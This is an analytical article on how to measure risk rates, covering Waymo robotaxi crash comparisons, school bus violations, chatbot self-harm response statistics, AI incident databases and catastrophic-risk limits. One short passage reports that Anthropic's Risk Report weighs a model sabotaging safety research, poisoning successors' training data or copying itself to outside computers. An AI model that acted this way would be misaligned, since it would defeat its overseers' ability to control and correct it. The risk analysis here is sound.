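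Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a robotaxi in a dense city center should be compared with people who drive there. But the adjustment comes from a model that the company's researchers helped develop, and has a large effect in the city where it is hardest to check. The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

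Another dispute is over which human drivers to include. The average crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a careful driver would gain less from switching to a robotaxi than the average suggests. Someone who would otherwise drive home drunk would gain more. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare robotaxis either with how people actually drive or with how well they could. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober or drunk drivers cover, so a separate rate for each group would need an estimated denominator.

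Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on what people tell the police. Waymo cites a study of its liability claims over 25 million miles, which found that its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so having newer vehicles explains little of Waymo's advantage. But Waymo employees worked on the study, and Teoh and colleagues note that outside researchers have limited access to claims data.

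### Empty miles

Robotaxis drive empty on the way to each passenger, and often while waiting for a request. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, found that Waymo's cars in California had no passenger for about 46% of their miles between August 2023 and December 2025. Monthly filings collected by Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxis, show that the share was 51% in 2024, when Waymo drove most of the miles in the IIHS study, and about 42% in June 2026.

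There is more than one way to allow for this. The next table uses the IIHS crash counts and assumes that the cars carried no passengers for 51% of their miles in every city. Of the 64 cars that crashed, 33 were carrying passengers.

| | Waymo crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes, all miles | 1.28 | −68% |
| Crashes with passengers, miles with passengers | 1.34 | −67% |
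| All crashes, miles with passengers | 2.60 | −36% |

The middle row is the right one for a passenger deciding whether to get in, and empty miles barely affect it. The top row is more suitable for pedestrians and other drivers, because they share the road with empty cars as well as occupied ones.

The bottom row suits a city that wants to know what happens when people give up their own cars for robotaxis. The trip to collect a passenger is then extra driving, so its crashes belong in the comparison. At the 42% share for June 2026, the reduction would be about 46%. If riders would otherwise have used Uber or Lyft, the top row is again closer, because those drivers also cover many of their miles without a passenger, more than 40% by an estimate Abdelhalim cites.

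Empty cars also lower the injury rate, since nobody inside can get hurt. Of the 31 empty Waymos that crashed, 25 were in crashes that caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 that carried passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo makes a similar point using crashes in which airbags went off, which they do whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in those crashes is 82%, so empty seats can't explain most of the benefit.

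Waymo also says that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That equals the number of crashes prevented only if a person would otherwise have driven every one of those miles, including those the cars drove empty. If only 58% of the miles replaced human driving, the number prevented would be about 410.

Rates per trip have the same problem. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* gives 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips for Waymo in California in the last quarter of 2025, up from 6.2 in the previous quarter. That is an increase of about 15% per trip, but trips had grown slightly longer, so the increase per mile was about 10%, which could easily be due to chance. The count includes minor collisions, so the rate can't be compared directly with police records for human drivers.

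In that quarter, Waymo's cars drove an average of 6.6 miles per trip, 3.7 of them with a passenger. At the crash rates in the IIHS study, they would have 8.4 reportable crashes per million trips. People driving themselves the same 3.7 miles would have about 15. This 44% reduction is close to the reduction per occupied mile, as expected, because the passenger travels the same distance either way.

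### Cheap rides and extra travel

If robotaxis become cheap enough, people may take trips they would not otherwise have made. By the earlier break-even formula, a 68% cut in the crash rate still reduces total crashes unless miles driven roughly triple. Waymo, however, says that because it prevents more than 80% of serious crashes, total driving would have to grow by over 80% for crashes to increase, which it considers unrealistic.

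That calculation is wrong. If robotaxis replaced all human driving and cut the crash rate by 80%, total miles would have to increase by 400% to cancel the benefit. But if they replaced only 1% of a city's driving, a 4% increase in the city's total driving would cancel it, provided that robotaxis did all the extra driving.

A more useful measure is the share of Waymo's miles that replace human driving. If Waymo's crash rate is 68% lower than that of human drivers, total crashes fall as long as at least 32% of its miles do. If 42% of its miles are empty and riders would otherwise drive themselves, at least 55% of the miles with a passenger must replace car trips. For injury crashes, Waymo's own figure of an 82% lower rate reduces that threshold to about 31%. The remaining passenger miles could be new trips or trips that people would have made on foot or by bus.

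Those thresholds look achievable, but mileage records don't show what riders would have done instead. Waymo cites studies in which shared driverless cars greatly reduce total driving. Abdelhalim's data show little sign of this so far. The average trip carried about 1.4 people throughout the period, with little evidence of strangers sharing rides.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its lights flashing and its stop arm out. In late 2025, the Austin school district complained that Waymo's driverless cars kept driving past its stopped buses. Its letter, in the files of the federal road safety agency NHTSA, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated its software.

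School Transportation News later compared 25 Waymo violations with those by other drivers. Waymo had just over 100 cars in Austin, or about one violation for every four cars. The area's 2.1 million other vehicles had one for every 263. Per vehicle, Waymo had 65 times as many violations, but it committed only about 0.3% of the total.

Neither figure is a good guide to how the cars behave near a bus. A robotaxi is on the road for much of the day, while most private cars are parked. If Waymo's mileage in Austin was spread evenly over 2025 and the first half of 2026, its cars drove about 8 million miles in the seven months in question and had about 3.1 violations per million miles. Other drivers had about 1.5, based on the human mileage in the IIHS study. By this measure, Waymo's rate was about twice as high as that of other drivers, rather than 65 times. Even this may be unfair to Waymo, because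 the human miles cover the whole urban area and the school district covers only part of it.

The best denominator for school bus violations would be the number of times a car meets a stopped school bus. Waymo's safety chief, quoted by Education Week (2026), said that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country and do better than human drivers. The article also gives a survey-based estimate that drivers nationwide commit 42 million violations a year. That total can't support the claim without the number of times those drivers met a stopped bus. Dividing the violations in Austin by Waymo's national encounters would not help either, because the two counts cover different places.

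In an investigation involving a Waymo and a school bus, the NTSB describes stop-arm cameras that capture vehicles failing to stop. That gives the numerator of a violation rate but not the denominator, which also includes the vehicles that do stop. A district could station observers on a sample of routes to count those vehicles.

*The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the safety researcher Philip Koopman, criticizes Waymo's response to its school bus violations. Waymo told an Austin television station that it had 12 times fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers. That may be true, but a rate over all miles can hide a fault that appears only near school buses, just as a rate per flight hour can hide a fault that appears only at landing. Waymo also points out that none of the violations led to a collision. But even if each violation had an 11% chance of causing a collision, 25 violations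 would still produce no collisions about one time in twenty.

NHTSA has since questioned whether Waymo's repair worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles in November. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished updating its software on November 17, 2025, but that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The total number of incidents is not public.

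The update may have helped even if most of the violations happened after it. Suppose there were 20 violations in 100,000 encounters before the update and 30 in 300,000 after it. The rate per encounter would have halved, even though 60 percent of the violations came after the update. But halving the rate may not be enough. The law requires every car to stop every time, and Waymo's added mileage does nothing to protect a child crossing the road.

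### Cars with a supervising driver

Tesla also publishes safety figures per mile, including for cars using its driver assistance software. The driver assistance figures need a different comparison from Waymo's because a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and take over when necessary. The crash rate therefore measures the software and the driver together. It could be low because the software is good or because drivers correct its mistakes, and it doesn't show how often the cars would crash if nobody were watching.

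The type of road also affects the crash rate. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and four on city streets, and divide their driving equally between them. Their overall rate is 2.5. If 90% of the miles driven with an assistance system are on highways, and the system has no effect on safety, its rate will be 1.3, which looks like a 48% improvement. Separate figures for highways and other roads would correct for this, but they wouldn't show whether the system or the driver prevented crashes.

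IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that supervision brings its own risks, since drivers get bored or trust the system too much. A company could report how often drivers intervened, but drivers also intervene when there is no danger and may fail to respond to real danger.

### Deaths

No driverless car in the IIHS study was in a fatal crash. In the same cities, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This counts each vehicle separately, so it is higher than the number of fatal crashes per mile. At that rate, over 50 million miles, Waymo could expect only about one fatal crash and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

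At the human rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. The company says it still hasn't driven enough to tell whether its own rate differs, and it reports fatal crashes only as part of the broader category of serious injury or death. Its published percentages imply about three crashes in that category, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Whether the difference in fatal crashes looks convincing could depend on how many of those three were fatal. If Waymo's true rate matched the human one, it would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, and one or none about 2% of the time.

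The large drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, unless Waymo's serious crashes are unusually likely to kill. In Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is weaker evidence because it depends on how realistic the simulations were. If the true reduction in fatal crashes were only 20%, it would take roughly 4 billion miles of driving to show it.

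### The miles nobody reports

Waymo's record is unusually easy to study because the company chose to publish its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, a former competitor, to be reportable or possibly reportable, but they could not calculate a crash rate without mileage data. They also could not calculate a rate for 25 crashes of Waymo cars supervised by a person, because Waymo publishes only its driverless miles.

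Even the mileage figures for driverless cars lack important details. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo might be worse at driving in the dark, or it might do more of it. Nearly half of its crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, and that difference has the same two possible explanations. Analysts have raised another limit, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

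*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a September 2026 paper by Lin, Guo and colleagues, treats this as a general problem with AI systems already in use. Regulators collect crash reports to spot defects, and reports that work well for that purpose may still not support a comparison between companies. For a fair comparison, researchers need to decide what they want to know, then find a measure of exposure that fits.

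Lin and colleagues also note that the company running a system usually has both the best exposure data and an interest in the result. They would still let companies take part in this research, since outsiders often couldn't do it without them, but they want the definitions and benchmarks to be open to checking. Waymo partly does this by publishing its crash list and the miles behind its benchmarks.

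IIHS wants the government to require companies to report supervised and driverless miles separately, by month and place. It also wants a single record for each crash and the injury scale that police use. These changes would let researchers calculate basic rates for every company without reading hundreds of crash descriptions. Regulators would still have to request separately the number of school buses a car meets and the share of its miles driven with a passenger.

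## Chatbot harms and AI incident counts

Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of the miles in a driverless car's crash rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) measures suicidal conversations on ChatGPT as a share of users and as a share of messages. It estimates that around 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

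The first figure, 0.15%, is about one user in 670. IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at around 800 million, which makes that share 1.2 million people. Some news outlets led with the share and others with the total. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self harm* repeated OpenAI's point that such conversations are rare. In Australia, Cyber Daily ran the headline *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025). In Germany, heise online's *ChatGPT* referred to "millions of people", which is more than OpenAI's figures support.

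The total is more useful for planning crisis services, while the share is more useful for judging how typical these conversations are. Neither measures harm done by ChatGPT, because people have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot. The total would grow with the number of users even if every response were excellent.

A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If a new random 0.15% of users had such a conversation each week, about 7.5% would have at least one in a year, but if the same people had them every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.15%.

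Small errors matter a great deal at such low rates. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users, those users would make up a third of the 0.15%. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. It warned that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable.

OpenAI's May 2026 follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, gives no new share of users. It reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%" but doesn't give the starting rate. A rise from 60% to 90% would cut unsafe responses by three quarters, while a rise from 20% to 30% would cut them by only an eighth.

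### Poor responses about self-harm

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when Americans sought support in 2024 and 2025.

The estimate of American chatbot users began with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States, and ChatGPT received between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. Scaling up to include the other chatbots gave about 34 million American users a week at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.

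They then assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. Their total of 4 million conversations for 2024 implies an average of about 51 million users a week (51 million × 0.0015 × 52). The total of 12 million for 2025 implies about 154 million.

They used OpenAI's test results for successive models to estimate the share of poor responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They then multiplied each month's number of conversations by that month's share and added up the results.

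| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations with a poor response | 60% | 33% |
| Poor responses at the 2024 rate | 2.4 million | 7.2 million |

The rate of poor responses fell by almost half, while their number rose by two thirds. The last row, which is not in the paper, suggests that better models avoided about 3.2 million poor responses in 2025, assuming the improvement did not attract the extra users.

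The totals are probably much too high. OpenAI picked its test conversations because they were likely to produce poor responses, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If the error rate in real conversations was a tenth of the test rate in both years, there would have been 240,000 poor responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025.

The trend would be the same, though, and it has some support from real conversations. OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standards became 65% less common after it improved the August 2025 model, compared with a 60% drop (from 20% to 8%) in the calculation.

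The most important assumption is that ChatGPT's figures hold for other chatbots. Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, had 45 million monthly users in 2025 and is popular with teenagers. Its characters tend to agree with users, and most of the widely reported suicides linked to chatbots involve teenagers.

If the other chatbots had about 40% of the conversations in late 2025 and had not improved at all, there would have been about 5.3 million poor responses that year, or 44% of conversations. The rate would still have fallen, but by much less. A parent of a teenager who uses Character.AI can learn little from either average.

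The calculation also applies OpenAI's single October 2025 estimate of 0.15% to every week of both years. It counts one conversation per user per week, so it misses any further conversations that week and counts a three-week conversation three times.

Using calendar years hides a large change within 2025. The paper's inputs imply about 31,000 poor responses a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. The weekly total ended about where it started, even though there were seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

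Users may ignore a poor response or come to harm after a good one, so a count of poor responses is not a count of injuries. To estimate the net effect, researchers would also need to know what these people would have done without a chatbot. Some might have called a friend or a crisis line, and others might have told nobody.

### A format for the question and four kinds of trend

Mengesha and colleagues propose a standard format for such questions, called SORT, in which the analyst specifies the *subject* at risk, the *opportunity* for harm, the *risk event* to count and the *timeframe*. In the self-harm case, the subject is conversations between Americans and chatbots, and the opportunity is that the user seeks support, which together define the denominator. The risk event, a poor response, is the numerator, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

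The format makes it harder to change the denominator unnoticed, but the analyst still has to choose one. Using the number of teenagers instead of the number of conversations could give a different answer.

The next step is to compare the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per unit of exposure.

| Category | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising |
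| Mitigating | Rising | Falling |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising |
| Receding | Falling | Falling |

The self-harm case counts as "mitigating", which sounds reassuring even though the estimated total grew by two thirds. By the earlier break-even formula, total harm in this category can rise or fall, depending on whether exposure grows fast enough to offset the lower rate. Mengesha and colleagues say analysts should always report the underlying estimates too, and a third column for total harm would help them remember to do so.

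To allow for errors, they ran a simulation in which the harm estimates could be off by a factor of 2 and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. It gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. These weights depend on rough guesses about the size of the errors. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure rate. An error in the number of users would therefore largely cancel out when harm is divided by exposure.

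For driverless cars, which have official crash reports and better mileage estimates, the same method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. In three other cases, Mengesha and colleagues could not choose a category.

The right denominator for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms would include failed attacks, and nobody has a full count of those. In records collected by the telecoms company Verizon, data breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the records didn't give the firm's size.

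Mistakes by facial recognition software have also led to wrongful arrests. Campaigners have documented a few cases a year, but state and local police run most of the searches, and there is no national count of theirs.

The third was investment scams that use deepfakes, which are fake videos, images or voices made with AI. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Nobody knows how many scam messages people received. An easier denominator is the 249 million American adults who use the internet, but that number barely changes from year to year, so complaints per user would rise about as fast as total complaints.

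### What incident databases count

Without direct measurements of harm, researchers often use public databases of news reports. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database, which relies on contributors' submissions, had 1,460 incidents. An OECD monitor that uses AI to sort news stories had 9,218.

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database's yearly count grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects more media scrutiny and that most harms never reach the database.

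The number of reported incidents is the product of three things:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported.

Suppose reports rise by 50% while use triples. If the share of harms that are reported stays the same, harm per use halves. If that share doubles, harm per use falls by three quarters, and if it halves, harm per use doesn't change.

Changes in reporting affect an incident count less when most incidents are already reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that American aviation systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife. Better reporting could raise that count by only about 10%. By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. If all of them complained,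 the count would grow about 21-fold with no increase in fraud.

The self-harm case shows how easily reporting can distort a count. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching harms and found 2 in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about harmful chatbot characters and the other about OpenAI's own statement on suicidal users, so OpenAI made the problem look thousands of times worse by publishing its data. The same search of the OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

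The databases are also more likely to include some kinds of harm than others. A shocking chatbot response to an American user can make the news within hours, but a credit-scoring program may unfairly reject people in certain neighborhoods for years without anyone writing an article about it.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well news reports track a more complete record. It compared driverless car incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state had up to 22. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, and allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to no more than 0.199.

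They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", modeled on the phases of an epidemic. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This is good evidence against using the database to follow monthly changes, but weaker evidence about longer trends, because monthly counts between 0 and 4 vary a lot by chance.

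Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the decline was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models need help from experts who know where and how companies use a system. They showed how an expert could use the database's reports to spot when Waymo and its former competitor Cruise expanded or withdrew. But this was not a blind test, and it assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, which a safety monitor should be checking.

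The denominator is much weaker when there is no mileage to use. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars" that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, had given to eight deepfake programs. Stars indicate programmers' interest, but one person can make thousands of fake videos with a single program. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, rather than the risk per deepfake, and caution that other analysts might draw the phase boundaries differently.

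### Incidents compared with use

Insurers want an incident rate for AI too. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile. They built an index of incidents from the AI Incident Database, from lawsuits, and from disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Their index of use combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on AI, which gets double weight.

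Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew to 3.8 times its starting value and the use index grew to 19.3 times, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%. The ratio fell by at least 69% with any single source removed, and it fell in 44 of the 45 combinations tested with one or two sources removed.

These checks show that the direction doesn't depend on one unusual source, but they can't rule out a bias shared by several sources. If the share of incidents reported had fallen by 80%, the ratio would have dropped just as far without any improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database has grown, because individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine.

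The size of the decline depends heavily on the unit. Incidents in the database fell by 91% relative to business spending over the two years. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports fell by only 12.5% relative to ChatGPT messages between 2024 and 2025. Spending can grow because companies buy more expensive models, and newer models may process far more text per answer. Neither change necessarily gives AI more opportunities to cause harm.

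The incident index is even harder to interpret. Some company disclosures concern accounts that Anthropic banned, and a ban may prevent harm. A company that gets better at finding misuse will appear to have more incidents. Trout and colleagues also note that they had only three yearly data points, that several sources lacked figures for 2023 and that businesses rarely disclose their own AI failures.

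The ratio gives every incident the same weight, but Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Their examples run from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If incidents per use fell by 80% while the average loss per incident grew tenfold, losses per use would double.

Use has probably grown faster than reported incidents, but it is much less certain that AI has become safer per use. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which presumably has an interest in showing that those risks are insurable. Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, co-wrote all three papers, so their shared approach is not independent confirmation.

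### Three denominators for medical AI

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that counts of AI failures can't be interpreted without a measure of how often failure was possible. Santoro considers driverless cars the one field where this problem largely doesn't exist. That overstates the case, since federal rules don't require companies to report their miles. But Santoro is right that medicine is harder, because people could reasonably disagree about what to count.

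Santoro suggests three possible units: each model output, each decision a clinician makes with an AI recommendation, and each patient encounter in which AI is active. Santoro says each implies a different theory of responsibility, but doesn't state the theories. The last column below gives one plausible reading of them. The numbers are for an invented hospital where 20 patients a year come to harm in cases that involve AI.

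| Unit | Number a year | Rate of harm | Who the rate points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 2 million | 1 in 100,000 | The developer |
| AI-assisted decision | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | The clinician and the hospital |
| Patient encounter | 10,000 | 1 in 500 | The hospital |

Measuring harm per output treats it as a product defect, but a developer could halve the rate by running the model twice as often in the background. A single hospital stay can already trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which no clinician sees. Hospitals also can't use their current records to trace a patient's injury to a specific output.

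The rate per decision is based on the moments when AI can change a patient's care. It seems the best of the three for checking how well clinicians and software work together. Most electronic health records don't flag these decisions, though better record-keeping could fix that.

The rate per encounter is the easiest to estimate, but it gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the diagnosis. It also has an advantage that Santoro doesn't mention, which is that wards without AI have patient encounters too. Researchers could randomly assign some wards to use AI and compare their harm per encounter with that of the other wards. They could not compare harm per model output, because the wards without AI would have no outputs.

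Without such a comparison, none of the three rates can show that AI caused the harm.

Santoro also wants separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. Suppose 9 of the invented hospital's 9,000 insured patients are harmed, along with 11 of its 1,000 uninsured patients. The overall rate of 1 in 500 would hide that uninsured patients face 11 times the risk insured patients do.

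### What reporting laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Santoro expected this requirement to start in August 2026. But an amendment in force since July 27 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The reporting duty presumably has little practical effect until those dates.

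The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The postponement concerns high-risk systems, so it should not affect this duty.

California's law on advanced AI models and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues explain that both apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system. Neither law requires the reports to be made public. Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that requires reporting specific to AI, but Wei and Heim also count China, where AI services must report illegal content to the government.

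Mengesha and colleagues describe no duty in the EU, California or New York laws to report the number of users or conversations alongside incidents. The closest is an EU requirement that providers monitor systems after release by collecting and analyzing relevant data. That data could include exposure, but neither the Act nor the accompanying code of practice specifies a method, so two companies could comply while using different denominators.

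Laws that cover only the most serious incidents also miss harms that are small individually but large in total. Four million poor responses about self-harm would probably not trigger a report under California's law, because no single response is a catastrophe.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about smaller failures. A detailed internal record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, as McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, where information sharing is already normal, and points to H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define the main terms and create a path to federal reporting. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies to account, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports.

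McGregor also tells company lawyers that AI is broadly getting safer and that incident reports are the most effective way to show it. Reports alone can't show this while use is growing so fast. Companies would also need to publish how many people use each product and, for problems like self-harm, how many conversations involve the problem. Those numbers would probably be less damaging in court than a list of injuries.

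## Risk estimates for AI catastrophes that have not happened

Crash rates and chatbot statistics are based on countable events. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind covered by Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing its most severe risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Companies still have to decide whether to build and release the next model, so they estimate the chance of such an event, and the estimate needs a unit.

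### Why harm per query fails

Suppose chatbots have given a trillion answers without a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 3 in a trillion per answer. That looks very low, but it still allows an average of three catastrophes next year if people get another trillion answers.

Counting years without a catastrophe doesn't help much in estimating the risk. Four such years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual chance of catastrophe as high as 53%. Most of those years also involved much weaker models than today's. And the record could never include an extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

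The damage also doesn't grow in proportion to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an internal system called Model 2, which the company does not plan to release, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the AI writer Mowshowitz. The dangers Anthropic considers include a model tampering with safety research, poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself to outside computers. Model 2 has no public conversations to use as a denominator, and one successful act of sabotage could matter more than millions of ordinary requests.

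Finally, a catastrophe may end the exposure. At a constant 1% chance per year, multiplying the rate by 100 years gives one expected event. If the events were car crashes, some centuries would have none and others two or three. Extinction can happen only once, with a 63% chance over the century, and nobody could learn from it to reduce later risk.

### Per model, per developer and across the industry

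Suppose five developers each release four models a year. Each model answers 100 billion queries and has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe over its whole period of use. If the risks are independent, the accumulation formula gives these figures:

| Unit | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One query | about 1 in 100 trillion |
| One model | 0.1% |
| One developer's releases in a year | 0.4% |
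| All developers' releases in a year | 2.0% |
| All developers' releases in a decade | 18% |

The per-model figure is useful for deciding whether to release a model. It works poorly as a limit, because a company that splits one large release into four small updates gets four risk allowances instead of one. A yearly limit on each developer avoids this, but the total allowed risk still grows when new developers enter the market. The last two rows show the risk the public faces.

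If ten models each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6% if the risks are independent. If all ten share a flaw and would fail together, it is 1%. The chance cannot exceed 10%, however the risks are related, so a regulator who wants to keep it at or below 1% can allow each model 0.1% without knowing whether the models share a flaw.

Models from different developers could plausibly fail for the same reasons, since developers use similar training methods and some train on the output of each other's models. For a given risk per model, shared causes lower the chance that at least one model fails, but they also make a second company's model a poor backup for the first.

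*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, rather than the risk from a single model. In its June progress report, METR considered periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of single models. That seems right for risks inside a company, where a model can be at work for months before its release, or without ever being released. But the length of the period matters when reading the estimates, because a 1% risk per month comes to about 11% per year, even if the monthly risk doesn't rise.

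### Limits for nuclear and industrial accidents

Nuclear regulators faced the same problem of limiting accidents too rare to count. A common benchmark for existing reactors, also used by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is a core-damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The world has about 440 power reactors. If each were exactly at that limit, there would be an average of 0.044 core-damage accidents a year, or one about every 23 years. If the number of reactors tripled, the average would rise to more than one every eight years, even though every reactor still met the benchmark.

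Core damage does not always harm the public, because a containment building may hold the radioactive material. Regulators therefore set a stricter benchmark for large releases, often 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the benchmark implies about two core-damage events. The three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, damaged five reactor cores, because one tsunami disabled three reactors at Fukushima. If the true rate matched the benchmark, there would be about a 32% chance of three or more events, but only about a 5% chance of five or more. The record therefore looks consistent with the benchmark if we count accidents, but its consistency is doubtful if we count reactors. Counting accidents is fairer here, since the calculation assumes independent events.

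Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, many of which have long records. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of an argument that a model is safe, so they can adopt the nuclear industry's unit of risk more easily than its method of estimating risk.

Regulators also limit more than one kind of risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable. It separately suggested that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site should be no more than 1 in 5,000 per year.

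Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 of the million people nearby. The average resident's yearly risk is one in a million, which HSE would regard as broadly acceptable. But the accident is five times as frequent as HSE's criterion for large accidents allows, so a regulator that limited only individual risk would overlook it.

For human extinction, the two kinds of risk coincide, because everybody dies in the same event. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade gives each person an average risk of death of about 1% a year, roughly 100 times HSE's limit for a member of the public. This comparison gives no extra weight to the loss of all future generations.

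### Low risk in July, 10% within a decade

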